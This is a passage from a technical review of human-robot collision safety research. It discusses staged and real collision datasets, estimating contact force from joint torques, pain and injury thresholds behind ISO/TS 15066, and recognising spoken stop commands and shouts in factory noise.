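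Avogaro and colleagues used HARPER to compare predictions based on motion capture with predictions based on Spot's own cameras. Their best forecaster predicted 95% of unintended contacts a second ahead using motion capture, with a false-alarm rate of 6%, but only 65% using Spot's cameras, with a false-alarm rate of 9%. Because Spot is low, its cameras capture only part of a nearby person's body, and another model has to fill in the missing joints. The share of deliberate touches predicted fell much less, from 96% to 90%.

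With Spot's cameras, the system still predicted about two thirds of the crashes, even though its forecasts placed the joints an average of 37 centimetres from their true positions, nearly four times the contact threshold. The crashes may have been easy to guess.

### What acting changes

Avogaro and colleagues told the students in HARPER to bump into Spot as if by accident, and Plahl and colleagues gave their actor a similar instruction. But a student in HARPER knows from the first step whether the walk will end in a crash, a stop or a sidestep. Someone who intends to crash may walk straight and steadily, and someone who intends to stop may slow down early. An observer could then see the ending in the walk a second ahead, which wouldn't be possible in a real accident because the person doesn't know the collision is coming.

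The benchmark results fit this explanation. Both teams tested STS-GCN, the older forecaster. With motion capture data, it predicted 91% of the unintended contacts in HARPER, but it predicted only 61% of the collisions in CHICO, which were unplanned. This is weak evidence, because HARPER's body positions are also far more accurate and HARPER's robot stands still in most of the crashes.

An acted crash may be easy to foresee, but the body's movement at the moment of contact is still hard to forecast. Liu and colleagues found that their forecaster was off by 18 centimetres after one second when a student crashed into Spot's side, and by 21 centimetres when Spot was facing away. The error was less than 8 centimetres for a walk that ended in a sidestep to the right.

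People who expect a blow may brace for it by tensing an arm or shifting their weight. A tense arm gives way less easily than a relaxed one, so the force of the contact will differ. The recording also shows the bracing before the contact, so a detector trained on such clips could learn to recognise bracing instead of the collision. It would then score well on other acted clips but fail in a factory, where the person who gets hit has not braced.

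Actors also can't be surprised by a scripted blow, and surprise is sometimes the main hazard. *Toward Machine Risk Perception* (Wen, 2026) collects 126 risky events between people and humanoid robots from research papers, industrial demonstration reports and online videos. Eight were startle reactions, typically to a robot that moved abruptly or restarted unexpectedly near someone who wasn't paying attention. A person who jumps back can fall or hit something else without the robot touching them, and none of HARPER's or LiHRA's scripts includes this.

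In about 73% of Wen's events, at least two warning signs overlapped within a period of 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. For example, a robot's foot slips, its torso jerks and its weight shifts sideways just before it falls on somebody. An actor can easily copy a distracted look, but a staged accident would have to reproduce the whole sequence at the right speed to be good training data for an early-warning system. Wen's catalogue can help with scripting these accidents, but it has no synchronised sensor data, and its counts depend on what people chose to publish.

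CHICO avoids most of these problems because the operators were trying to finish a task and the collisions got in the way. But it is artificial in its own way, since everyone involved expected collisions, and the operators had taken a course on the arm and signed a consent form. After many harmless bumps from a slow robot, they probably became less careful than they would be near a fast one. Still, CHICO's method seems the better model for future recordings, because people can agree to mild contact during a session without knowing when it will come.

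### Blows that the robot softens

The robots in these recordings also operated under strict safety limits. Sampieri and colleagues capped the speed of every part of their arm at 0.2 metres a second and set a safety check at a force of 10 newtons, about the weight of a litre of water. An arm moving at 1 metre a second, as in the earlier example of separation monitoring, has 25 times the kinetic energy of the same arm at 0.2 metres a second. These precautions are right with real people, but they mean that CHICO contains no hard blows.

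CHICO apparently contains no trapped hands either. Sampieri and colleagues describe its collisions as unconstrained, meaning that they involve only the person and the robot, so it lacks the more dangerous kind of contact, in which the robot squeezes a person against a bench or wall.

The safety stop also affects the recording after contact. In CHICO the robot halted for a second after each collision, and the operator usually stood still and waited for it to start again. A detector trained on these clips might learn that a collision is followed by a pause in which nobody moves. If the stop failed, the person would presumably pull away or push back.

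Only LiHRA has enough data to estimate forces, which Plahl and colleagues derived from the joint torques. The handover collision produced a clear peak in the estimated force. The other two collisions stood out less, which they attribute to the controller absorbing part of the impact and the robot making a safety stop before the force became high.

The controller was of a type called an impedance controller, which makes the gripper behave as if a spring and a damper connected it to its planned path. In simplified form, the force it applies is

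$$F = K(x_d - x) + D(\dot{x}_d - \dot{x})$$

where $x_d$ is the planned position, $x$ the actual one, $K$ the stiffness of the imaginary spring and $D$ the damping. The further a person's body holds the gripper back from its planned position, the harder it pushes.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the stiffness is 500 newtons per metre and that a shoulder completely blocks a gripper whose planned speed is 0.25 metres a second. After 0.1 seconds the gripper is 2.5 centimetres behind its plan, and the spring pushes with 12.5 newtons. After 0.4 seconds it is 10 centimetres behind, and the force is 50 newtons. A stop after 0.1 seconds therefore produces a quarter of the spring force of a stop after 0.4 seconds. This calculation leaves out damping and the initial impact of the arm's moving mass.

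The forces in LiHRA thus depend on the particular controller, stopping time and actor. They can't show how hard the robot would have hit if it had stopped late, which is the most important case for a safety assessment. The estimates also contain a constant error of a few newtons because the arm model omits the weight of the gripper and its load. This error hardly matters for a hard blow, but it makes a light touch difficult to distinguish from the weight of a box.

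### Other datasets, before and since

Plahl and colleagues compared LiHRA with eight earlier datasets. COVERED has lidar data but no limb positions, and InHARD has detailed body tracking but no data on the robot's joints. FACT HRC has a few accidental collisions, but they are too rare and slight to be of much use. HARMONIC, in which a robot arm with a fork helps people eat, documents no collisions. Avogaro and colleagues list further datasets from mobile robots. THÖR-MAGNI, which follows people walking near a robot, contains no contact. HuRoN comes from a robot vacuum cleaner with a bump sensor, but it does not track the poses of people nearby.

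Several related datasets have come out since September 2025, but none contains recordings of a robot hitting a person with synchronised video, force and sound. The closest, described in *Multimodal Anomaly Detection for Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), has video and joint torques from a person handing a cup to a robot and getting it back. It includes only 17 failures, such as dropped cups, collisions with surrounding objects and an extra person in the scene.

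Equipment is not the main obstacle to recording collisions with people. *PRISM* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) contains 45 hours of robots doing industrial assembly under human control, recorded with synchronised cameras, force sensors and touch sensors. But the robots touch components, which can acceptably be squeezed thousands of times. The hazards in *SafeCasa* (2026), a dataset on household robots, are also dropped objects and collisions with objects.

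The larger new collections of collisions are synthetic. In *R2RI*, Magrini, Catalini and colleagues (2026) generated about 5,000 videos with labels for every frame in which two humanoid robots touch. The robots copy the recorded movements of pairs of people. *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) includes simulated collisions with people.

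For *ROBOSHACKLES*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026) generated videos of injuries. They started from real videos of robot arms at work, used an image editor to place a dangerous object near a person or a hand, and used a video generator to produce what happens next. They made 7,200 hazardous clips, including scenes of fires, electrical hazards, water and falling objects. People reviewed the clips and discarded those with implausible motion.

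Yin and colleagues justify this method by arguing that nobody can safely or ethically collect real footage of robots harming people. They are surely right about injuries, but researchers can record mild contact with consent and a slow arm, as the 226 collisions in CHICO show. Repeating this approach while also saving joint torques and recording sound would fill much of the gap.

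## Force and touch: measuring contact without injuring people

Many cobots have a torque sensor in each joint, so they can estimate the force of a contact without extra equipment. Torque is turning force, measured in newton metres. When someone pushes against the arm, the joints resist and their torques change.

### From joint torques to a force

The joints also need torque to lift and accelerate the arm itself, which Plahl and colleagues subtracted in their force estimates for LiHRA:

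$$\tau_{\text{ext}} = \tau_{\text{measured}} - \tau_{\text{model}}$$

$$\tau_{\text{model}} = M(q)\ddot{q} + C(q,\dot{q})\dot{q} + G(q) + F_f(\dot{q})$$

Each $\tau$ is a list with one torque per joint, and $\tau_{\text{ext}}$ is the part that comes from outside. The joint angles, speeds and accelerations are $q$, $\dot{q}$ and $\ddot{q}$. The matrix $M(q)$ describes how strongly the arm resists acceleration in a given posture. $C(q,\dot{q})$ covers the Coriolis and centrifugal effects when several joints turn at once, $G(q)$ is the torque needed to hold the arm up against gravity, and $F_f(\dot{q})$ is friction.

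The arm in LiHRA doesn't measure its joint accelerations, so Plahl and colleagues calculated them from the recorded speeds with a Fourier transform, which splits a signal into waves that are easy to differentiate. This suits a finished recording, but a robot that must react to a collision can't wait for the rest of the signal. Live detectors often use a momentum observer instead. It predicts how the arm's momentum should change under the motor torques, gravity and friction, and treats any other change as contact. *A Mixed-Perception Approach for Safe Human–Robot Collaboration in Industrial Automation* (Mohammadi Amin, Rezayati and colleagues, 2020) calls this the most common method.

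The next step is to convert the outside torques into a force at the tool. This requires the Jacobian $J$, a matrix that gives the speed of the tool for any set of joint speeds. Its transpose works in the other direction and gives the joint torques that a force at the tool produces, so $\tau_{\text{ext}} = J^{\top}F_{\text{ext}}$. Solving for the force gives

$$F_{\text{ext}} = (J^{\top})^{\dagger}\,\tau_{\text{ext}}$$

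$F_{\text{ext}}$ has six entries, three for force and three for twisting. The arm has seven joints, so $J$ isn't square and has no ordinary inverse. The dagger stands for the pseudoinverse, which finds the force that best fits the seven torques.

For a single joint, the contact force is the torque divided by the distance from the joint to the point of contact. *Acceptance of Industrial Collaborative Robots by People With Disabilities in Sheltered Workshops* describes a KUKA arm with its maximum torque set to 25 newton metres, placed so that it would touch a participant about 0.8 metres from the joint. The force there would be 25/0.8, or about 31 newtons. At 0.2 metres from the joint, the same torque would produce 125 newtons. LiHRA's formula assumes that contact happens at the tool, so it gives the wrong force if the robot's elbow hits a worker's shoulder.

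Any mistake in the model also looks like an outside force. The constant error of a few newtons in LiHRA arises this way, because $G(q)$ omits the weight of the gripper and of any box it holds. Suppose the box weighs 3 newtons and a worker pushes the gripper sideways with 4. The two forces are at right angles, so the estimate is 5 newtons. If the worker pushes upwards with 3 newtons instead, the push cancels the error and the estimate is zero. A fixed correction would account for the gripper but not for the box, which the robot holds only some of the time. Plahl and colleagues recommend adding the load to the model.

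Arms without torque sensors have a further source of error. Kwon, Jin and Lee (2021), in *Uncertainty-Aware Knowledge Distillation for Collision Identification of Collaborative Robots*, explain that such arms have to infer torque from motor current. The model must then account for friction between the motor and the arm, and the result is generally less precise.

The simplest detector reports contact whenever the external torque exceeds a threshold. The threshold has to be higher than the model's errors, or the robot will stop every time it picks up a box. But a high threshold misses light touches, and no threshold can distinguish a deliberate push from an accidental knock.

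### Recordings of touches and blows

A program that learns to tell collisions from deliberate touches needs examples of both. Kang's *Human-Robot Physical Contact Classification Dataset* describes 2,375 one-second recordings of a UR10e arm's motion data, of which 800 have no contact, 800 have intentional contact and 775 have a collision. Kang assigned 1,800 recordings to training and 575 to validation. The description omits the number of people, the robot's speed and how the collisions came about. The download page, last updated in December 2023, contains no files, so other researchers can't check the description against the data.

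Mohammadi Amin and colleagues collected separate contact and vision data from volunteers around a Franka arm. The contact data have five labels: no contact, and intentional or accidental contact on each of two segments of the arm. Each example records the torque, estimated external torque, angle and speed of each of the seven joints over a short period, for a total of 28 signals.

For the vision data they used two Kinect cameras, so that one could see the person if the robot blocked the other. The five labels are passing through, observing, observing from dangerously close, interacting, and failure to see the person. They argue that it is hard to tell from images alone whether someone dangerously close is observing or wants to work with the robot, and that touch can supply the missing information. This is plausible, but they trained a separate network on each kind of data and left merging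 the two for later. Showing that touch corrects the camera's mistakes would take synchronised camera and touch recordings of the same events.

Kwon and colleagues recorded many more collisions, 5,586, by deliberately striking a 47-kilogram cobot equally often in six places. They logged the torque, current, angle and speed of all six joints a thousand times a second and labelled the first 0.2 seconds of each collision with the place struck. The data suit a program that works out where a blow landed. They contain no taps or guiding pushes, so a program trained only on them can't learn to tell such contact from an accident.

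The data all came from the same cobot, with 70% used for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing. A program can do well on this split because the test blows closely resemble the training blows. Recognising contact is harder when the person, robot, speed or posture is new.

In *Tactile Gesture Recognition with Built-in Joint Sensors for Industrial Robots*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2025) recorded taps, pushes and grabs on a Franka arm from five directions. Pressure sensors in a glove showed exactly when the hand was touching the robot. They trained several networks on data from three poses of the arm and tested them on a fourth.

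One network received spectrograms, which show how much of each frequency a signal contains over time. It identified 95.8% of the gestures in the new pose, about the same as in a familiar one. Another network received the raw signals, and its accuracy fell from 92.4% in the familiar pose to 71.2% in the new one. The two networks would have looked almost equally good if tested only on familiar poses.

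Even the better network missed 2% of contact and had a false-alarm rate of 4.6%, or almost three minutes of false contact per contact-free hour. Some of this came just after real touches, because the network was slow to detect that they had ended. All the touches were deliberate, so the results don't show how well it would detect a collision.

Song and colleagues mention earlier attempts to handle other changes. Fathi and colleagues built a detector that needs only partial retraining for new motions and speeds, and Rezayati and colleagues worked on transferring detectors between similar robots. Detectors also need testing with unfamiliar people, since one person's friendly tap may be as hard as another's accidental bump.

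### Deciding when to stop

The spectrogram network took about 48 milliseconds to detect a touch, which is fast enough to release a trapped hand but too slow to reduce the force of an impact. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *A Virtual Pressure and Force Sensor for Safety Evaluation*, point out that in an impact lasting 10 to 20 milliseconds, the force peaks before a protective stop can reduce it much. The robot's speed and mass before contact must therefore be low enough to keep the first impact mild.

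Rustler, Misar and Hoffmann (2026), in *Adaptive Collision Sensitivity for Efficient and Safe Human-Robot Collaboration*, used this idea to decide whether a robot should stop after a contact at all. Their UR10e wore a pressure-sensitive skin with 11 pads. The skin detected a contact and its location, and the program estimated the force from the speed $v$ of that part of the arm:

$$F_{\text{est}} = \frac{v\sqrt{k}}{\sqrt{m_R^{-1} + m_H^{-1}}}$$

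Here $k$ is the stiffness of the body part and $m_H$ its mass. The robot's effective mass $m_R$ describes how strongly the touched part of the arm resists a push in the direction of movement. It changes with posture, and the program calculates it from the same matrices that appear in the torque equations:

$$m_R = \frac{1}{u^{\top}\Lambda_v^{-1}u}, \qquad \Lambda^{-1} = J M^{-1} J^{\top}$$

The vector $u$ is the direction of movement, and $\Lambda_v^{-1}$ is the part of $\Lambda^{-1}$ that concerns motion in a straight line.

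Rustler and colleagues used ISO's values for the back of the hand, with a stiffness of 75,000 newtons per metre and a limit of 280 newtons for a blow. The human mass, $m_H$, was 5.6 kilograms, for a whole arm. If the robot's effective mass is 5 kilograms (an invented figure), the force reaches the limit at 0.63 metres a second. If a bench stops the hand from moving, $m_H$ is in effect infinite and the same blow produces 385 newtons, while the limit for a trapped hand is 140 newtons.

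In tests, the robot arm hit three hanging buckets of stones, which swung away as a human arm might, and a force-measuring device fixed to a table, which stood in for a trapped hand. The robot carried on if the estimated force was below the limit, and got over 45% more work done than with the usual method of stopping at every contact. A KUKA arm that senses contact through its joint torques was also tested in simulation.

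The gain is large, but it depends on accurate force estimates, and these were hard to check. The robot's safety system kept interrupting the tests, so Rustler and colleagues put foam on the measuring device, which lowered its readings by about 20%. A reading of 120 newtons would therefore mean a real force of about 150, which is over the limit. For the buckets, they calculated the force from how far each one swung, which they acknowledge underestimates it. The program also relied on advance information about which obstacles could move, but in a factory the same hand may be free at one moment and against a bench the next.

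Rustler and colleagues have published all their data, as they did for their earlier study, *Adaptive Electronic Skin Sensitivity for Safe Human-Robot Interaction* (2024). The earlier data include 36 runs in which the robot stopped after contact and 36 in which it moved away. The 2024 system ignored contacts until the pressure in the skin passed a threshold, which the team now warns could miss dangerous blows. Both datasets are useful for testing force estimates, but they contain no human reactions because the robot didn't hit anyone.

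### Where the pain limits come from

ISO's limits are meant to keep accidental contact from causing more than the onset of pain. Researchers have to press or strike volunteers to find where pain begins.

The pressure limits in ISO/TS 15066 come from a study of 100 healthy adults at the University of Mainz. Germany's statutory accident insurers paid for the study, and DGUV's *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body* summarises the results. The volunteers were 18 to 66 years old; 57 were men, and 40 were metalworkers. A machine called an algometer pressed a small square plunger with rounded edges against 29 places on the body, with steadily increasing force. DGUV's *Human mechanical strain limits (pain thresholds)* (2015) explains that the volunteers pushed a button when it began to hurt.

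The median volunteer felt pain at 15 newtons on the chewing muscle and at 58 on the pad of the index finger. Thresholds varied widely. On the finger, a tenth of volunteers felt pain by 35 newtons, while another tenth felt none until the force exceeded 102. The researchers found 16 bruises in 12,047 measurements, which is good evidence that slow squeezing usually hurts a healthy adult before it injures them.

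ISO had weaker evidence for its limits on blows and on contact with blunt surfaces. Behrens, Pliske and colleagues (2022) explain in *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* that ISO estimated these limits from the literature and considered them preliminary. The researchers therefore tested 112 volunteers at 28 places on the body, using an algometer for squeezing and a pendulum weighing 6.5 or 16.5 kilograms for blows. The experimenter released the pendulum from a higher position each time, increasing its speed by 0.05 metres a second, until the volunteer reported slight pain or the speed reached about 1.25 metres a second.

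The volunteers usually wore sleep masks and headphones playing nature sounds to keep them from bracing for the blow, which actors in a staged collision can do.

These are some of the force limits that Behrens and colleagues propose for blunt contact, in newtons:

| Body part | Squeeze | Blow |
|---|---|---|
| Chewing muscle | 40 | 70 |
| Temple | 60 | 90 |
| Abdomen | 60 | 90 |
| Back of the hand | 150 | 250 |
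| Pad of the index finger | 150 | 390 |
| Shin | 150 | 260 |

On average, the limit for a blunt blow is 1.8 times the limit for a squeeze. For the back of the hand, the proposed limits are close to the ISO limits that Rustler and colleagues used, at 150 newtons instead of 140 for a squeeze and 250 instead of 280 for a blow. For the face, ISO allows 65 newtons, according to the study in sheltered workshops, and the new limit for squeezing the chewing muscle is well below that.

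A limit at the onset of pain sounds as if it would spare nearly everyone from pain, but it doesn't. Behrens and colleagues fitted a curve for the share $q$ of people who feel pain by the time the force reaches $y$. Solved for the force, it is

$$y_q = e^{\beta_0 + \beta_1 x}\left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where $x$ is the proportion of men in the group and $\beta_0$, $\beta_1$ and $\alpha$ are constants fitted to each body part. For a blunt squeeze on the back of the hand, $\beta_0$ is 4.67, $\beta_1$ is zero and $\alpha$ is 0.28. They set the limit at $q = 0.75$, to match the ISO pressure limits. This gives 145 newtons, which they round to 150. At that force, three people in four already feel slight pain. Half feel it by 107 newtons, and a limit that spared nine people in ten would be about 58.

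Behrens and colleagues worry, conversely, that pain limits will make cobots too slow. They cite early findings that bruising and swelling begin at about three times the force that causes pain. Both points can be right, since the limits probably leave a fair margin before bruising but don't prevent pain.

The size of the object also matters. In *The influence of contact body size on superficial and deep tissue pain*, Lucas, Behrens and colleagues (2026) pressed square plungers of three sizes against the arms of 11 men. Just above the elbow, pain began at an average of 20 newtons with the 7-millimetre plunger, 64 with the 14-millimetre one and 32 with the 24-millimetre one. Dividing by area gives about 40, 32 and 6 newtons per square centimetre, so neither force nor average pressure predicts the pain. The Mainz study and the semi-sharp tests of Behrens and colleagues used the 14-millimetre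 size, which needed the most force to cause pain in this experiment. The sample was very small and the operator applied the force with a hand crank, but the result is a reason for caution about limits based on a single plunger size.

Results from different laboratories are difficult to combine for similar reasons. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* reports blows to 37 volunteers at two places on the body and finds that its results differ considerably from those of other studies because the contact conditions differ. The review *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) considers newer pain studies an advance on ISO's table of worst-case limits, and they do cover more kinds of contact. But Park, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots*, tested 90 men and no women, and Han, Park and colleagues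 (2022), in *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, tested 40 men. Behrens and colleagues found that men and women differ in pain threshold in some parts of the body, so limits based on men alone could be too high for women.

### Pig feet in place of hands

The volunteer studies used rounded or padded surfaces, but a cobot in an electronics factory may hold a circuit board with sharp edges. Researchers can't cut volunteers to test such contact, so in *Towards Unconstrained Collision Injury Protection Data Sets*, Kirschner, Yang and colleagues (2024) used the feet of dead pigs. The small rear claws stood in for fingers and the middle of the foot for the back of the hand.

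They tied each specimen to a pendulum with the effective mass of a human arm, so that it could swing away. A second pendulum represented the robot, with an effective mass of about 3 to 9 kilograms and a speed of 0.25 to 2 metres a second. It carried one of three aluminium shapes, which they call a wedge, an edge and a sheet. The edge, a sharp corner like that of a box, did the most damage.

Of 714 valid tests, 333 ended with cut skin and 19 with damage to tendon or bone. The bone damage was dents and small compression fractures, and no bone broke all the way through. Cuts were much less common at low speeds. With the lighter of two arm masses, the sharp corner cut the skin in 54% of tests across all speeds, in 25% at up to 1 metre a second, and in none at up to 0.5. With the heavier arm, it cut the skin in 17% of tests at up to 0.5 metres a second. Kirschner and colleagues conclude that injuries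 are unlikely below 0.5 metres a second. The results support that conclusion better for the wedge and the sheet, which caused no cuts at those speeds, than for the corner.

The forces are less certain. The corner cut the skin at an average of 448 newtons, with a standard deviation of 246. ISO's limit of 280 newtons for a blunt blow to the back of the hand is well within that range, so it shouldn't be used for sharp objects. But the sensor was only rated up to 500 newtons, and it took 300 readings a second. A 10-millisecond blow would produce about three readings, which could easily miss the peak. Behrens and colleagues took 10,000 readings a second in their pendulum tests.

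In a second experiment, Kirschner, Huber and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Based Injury Protection Database*, left out the forces because they showed no clear pattern. They reported the energy of the moving robot instead:

$$K = \tfrac{1}{2}\,m_R v^2$$

This time the robot pendulum hit the pig feet at an angle and slid along the skin, as a passing arm might. In 1,080 tests, hits at 70 degrees caused 80 cuts and hits at the shallower angle of 45 degrees caused 27. Direct hits, tested in the earlier experiment, were worse than either. Testing with direct hits is therefore the cautious choice for hands and fingers that are free to move.

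Kirschner and colleagues saw no cuts or abrasions with the heavier arm below 2.68 joules for the wedge, 1.10 for the sheet and 0.78 for the corner. A robot with an effective mass of 4 kilograms has 0.78 joules of kinetic energy at 0.62 metres a second. This doesn't show that the speed is safe, because the gentlest blow they tried with the corner had about 0.7 joules, so they could hardly have found a lower threshold. They say the corner needs tests at lower energies.

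Pig skin is also an imperfect substitute for human skin. It is between 1 and 6 millimetres thick, while the skin on the back of a human hand is about 2.3 millimetres thick. Kirschner and colleagues consider pig tissue robust and expect people to be no harder to injure, which would make the pig results upper limits for people. The blows often left dents in the dead skin, but the researchers couldn't tell which of these would have become bruises in a living hand.

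### Fractures, children and the face

Ethics committees allow researchers to hurt people slightly. For the study by Behrens and colleagues, the committee at Otto von Guericke University in Magdeburg approved blows to the head as well as the limbs. The researchers insured the participants against injury and excluded people whose health conditions could cause complications. They started with the arms and legs, and tested more vulnerable places only after confirming that pain began at forces well below those that cause injury. For blows to the head, they raised the speed in steps of only 0.01 metres per second.

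Doctors ruled out any test on the neck muscle because it lies close to important nerves. Behrens and colleagues therefore estimated their proposed neck limits as 1.2 times those for the temple. They took this ratio from the Mainz data on slow squeezing with a small plunger and assumed that it also holds for blows.

Every test stopped at slight pain, so the data don't cover higher forces. If a squeeze starts to hurt at 100 newtons, the bone might break at 500 or at 3,000. Pain depends on nerve endings and fracture on bone strength, so one threshold can't be calculated from the other. Multiplying the pain threshold by three gives, at best, a rough figure for bruises. Generated video can't supply the missing data either, because its contact physics is too inaccurate to produce realistic forces.

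For serious injuries, researchers have mostly used other substitutes. Before running their own tests, Kirschner and colleagues found only four relevant studies of blows to a body that is free to move away. One dealt with pain. Two dealt with serious injuries to the head, neck or chest and mainly used crash-test dummies. The fourth simulated strain in finger bones.

The volunteer studies include no children. Behrens and colleagues accepted only people of working age, which they put at 16 to 67 in Germany. Kirschner and colleagues cite a study by Fujikawa and colleagues (2013) that estimated children's injuries from car accident data, a sensible but distant substitute. A child's bones and skull differ from an adult's, and a robot arm that would touch an adult at the waist may be level with a child's head.

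DGUV also warns that the Mainz thresholds don't readily apply to people who are ill. The study in sheltered workshops relied on the ISO limits to judge a robot safe for workers with disabilities. The expected force was 31 newtons, less than half the limit of 65. The expected pressure was about 8 newtons per square centimetre against a limit of 110, but this assumed a contact area of 4 square centimetres. If a narrow edge touched the face over 0.3 square centimetres, the same force would produce a pressure close to the limit.

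Behrens and colleagues tested three places on the face and head: the forehead, the temple and the chewing muscle. They caution that pain thresholds vary even within small areas, so each limit applies only to the spot they tested. A pain threshold for the chewing muscle doesn't show how much force would damage an eye or break a tooth. Shin and colleagues note that ISO/TS 15066 sets no limit for a blow to the forehead because it doesn't allow collisions with the head.

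Robots can still hit people's heads by accident, so engineers study these impacts with models and instruments. Shin and colleagues simulated a UR5 arm striking a forehead, with skin modeled on pig tissue. At one point on the arm, the force reached 3.38 times the ISO limit for a squeeze, which they used because there was no limit for a blow. For *SkinAxis*, researchers swung a small cobot into a device that imitates the stiffness of a human head, with and without a soft covering on the robot. Such a test can show how much the covering reduces the force, but it can't show how much force breaks a nose.

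## Speech and sound: stop commands, alarm and reactions to robot errors

A microphone can pick up signs of trouble before the robot touches anyone, unlike joint torque sensors or an electronic skin. In a handover that is going wrong, the worker may hesitate, then shout "stop", then cry out when the gripper hits them, and the impact also makes a noise. A microphone sampling 16,000 times a second can time these sounds far more precisely than a lidar sensor could.

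A robot can use speech as a command or as evidence of the speaker's state. "Stop" may be a command from an agreed list, but it may also show that the speaker is frightened, and then pitch and loudness matter more than the word. A program that recognises commands has to work whoever is speaking, so it must ignore the differences between voices that a program estimating a worker's state depends on. Neither a gasp nor a "stop" meant for a colleague is a command to the robot, though the gasp is still evidence of the speaker's state.

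### Commands in factory noise

*A multi-task network for speaker and command recognition in industrial environments* (Bini, Percannella and colleagues, 2023) introduced MIVIA-ISC, a speech dataset with 31 English commands for an assembly line, such as "bring me the hammer" and "stop". Volunteers recorded 4,801 commands on their smartphones, and six text-to-speech services produced another 4,972. Roughly half of the dataset is other speech, because the robot has to ignore workers talking to each other.

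Their best network for commands recognised 97.2% of the test clips. This is weak evidence of how well it would work in a factory, because the test clips came from the same mixture of phone recordings, synthetic voices and public clips as the training data. The researchers also used the collection to test whether a network could identify the 562 speakers, so the test voices also appeared in the training data.

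Bini, Carletti and colleagues (2024), in *Robust speech command recognition in challenging industrial environments*, used at least 50,000 clips, about 2,000 of them recorded during daily operations at a Stellantis car plant in Italy. Their system was more than 90% accurate on both English and Italian commands and took 41 milliseconds on a small computer that fits on a robot. If that accuracy holds on the factory floor, the system would still get up to one command in ten wrong.

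In smaller tests, recognition varied by command. In *Instructing Hierarchical Tasks to Robots by Verbal Commands* (2023), one non-native English speaker said each of 16 commands ten times in quiet and ten times in noise like a busy restaurant's. The software recognised all 160 in quiet and 149 in noise. In noise, it recognised "stop robot" all ten times but missed "open tool" and "close tool" three times each. With only ten trials, the true failure rate for "stop robot" in noise could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

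*Assessing the Value of Multimodal Interfaces* reports a test in which 13 people spoke German phrases at a weld-inspection station, one metre from the microphone. Google's online recogniser got 82% of the commands right. The background noise came from a server and measured 44 decibels, much quieter than most factories.

The Bavarian Archive for Speech Signals' *Strange Corpus 2*, an older collection, has real workshop noise throughout. Ten men read 100 German sentences eight times in two noisy car-maintenance halls, and annotators marked all the noises. But the men were reading about car faults, such as a wrongly fitted mirror, from a screen and had no reason to sound alarmed.

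### Why calm speech is a poor stand-in for a shout

In *BERSting at the Screams*, Tuttösí, Dhillon and colleagues (2025) found that shouted speech had a higher pitch than calm speech and a different balance between low and high frequencies. Turning up the volume of a calm recording changes neither, so it doesn't reproduce a shout.

They asked 98 professional actors to speak, shout and scream English phrases at home, with a phone in various places, including a bag and the next room. The resulting dataset, BERSt, has about 3.75 hours of speech. They scored speech recognisers by word error rate:

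$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Here $S$ is the number of words the recogniser replaced with others, $D$ the number it left out, $I$ the number it added and $N$ the number spoken. The best recogniser, a version of OpenAI's Whisper, had an error rate of 23.3% on ordinary speech and 37.4% on shouts. The worst recogniser's error rate rose from 61.6% to 94.8%. Whisper's error rate also rose with distance, from 22.4% with the phone near the speaker's body to 45.3% with it outside the room.

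These rates probably overstate the errors a recogniser would make on a stop command. The phrases were nonsense, such as "zebra cats walking on lamps", so the recogniser couldn't use context to identify words, and a short list of expected commands should be easier. But Tuttösí and colleagues removed clips in which the phone had picked up only noise, so the rates exclude the worst failures, and the actors were in no danger. Newer recognisers may do better, but Katkov, Liotta and Vietti (2026), in *Speech recognition in adverse conditions*, still describe reliability in difficult acoustic conditions as an open concern.

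*Shouted Speech Compensation for Speaker Verification Robust to Vocal Effort Conditions* (2020) describes another useful set of shouts. Eleven men and eleven women each spoke 24 Finnish sentences normally and then shouted them. Half of the sentences were imperatives, so they are at least similar in form to "stop". But the set has only 528 shouts, or about 26 minutes, all recorded in a chamber without noise or echo.

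### Adding noise, echo and synthetic voices

Researchers often make up for missing recordings with speech augmentation, which means altering existing clips to produce new training examples. The simplest method adds noise. Let $s(t)$ be a clean recording, $n(t)$ a recording of factory noise, and $P_s$ and $P_n$ their average power. The mixture is

$$y(t) = s(t) + g\,n(t), \qquad g = \sqrt{\frac{P_s}{P_n}\,10^{-\text{SNR}/10}}$$

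SNR is the chosen signal-to-noise ratio in decibels. At 0 decibels, speech and noise have equal power, and at −10 decibels, the noise has ten times the power of the speech.

*Filterbank Learning for Noise-Robust Small-Footprint Keyword Spotting* (2022) uses clips made this way from *Speech Commands* (2018), a collection of single spoken words that includes "stop". The training clips have ratios down to 0 decibels. The test clips go down to −10 decibels and include noises missing from the training data, including noise from a second factory. This is a sensible test because a robot will meet noises that nobody recorded in advance. In the Stellantis study, Bini and colleagues increased the noise gradually during training, so the network learned from easy clips first.

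However, the voice in the mixture is still calm. A person working beside a loud press raises their voice to be heard, and adding the noise after recording doesn't reproduce this.

Echo needs a different calculation. Researchers record or simulate how a single click dies away in a room, which gives the room's impulse response, $h$. They then replace every moment of the clean speech with a series of delayed and weakened copies:

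$$y(t) = \sum_k h(k)\,s(t-k)$$

A reflection that travels 3.4 metres further than the direct sound arrives about 10 milliseconds later. The noise is added after the echo. Tuttösí and colleagues cite a study in which a network trained on clean and altered speech recognised emotions about equally well in both, though the echoes in that dataset were artificial too.

Text-to-speech programs can supply extra speakers, but their clips differ from recordings in ways unrelated to the words. In *Towards Aircraft Maintenance Metaverse Using Speech Interactions with Virtual Objects*, the synthetic clips had no background noise and the voice began at once, whereas people began to speak 0.5 to 1.5 seconds into a recording. A network could learn to use the initial silence as a clue, so the researchers added various noises to the synthetic clips and shifted the start of each voice by a random amount.

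To measure the gain from the extra clips, researchers would have to train the same network with and without them and test both versions on real recordings. *MIVIA Speech Command (FELICE Project)* (2025) makes this possible for synthetic voices by providing one training set with them, one without, and a test set of only real recordings from an industrial site. Its download page gives no scores. The accuracy of over 90% in the Stellantis study is for the complete system, so it doesn't show how much the added noise contributed. No figure for the gain on real factory speech was found.

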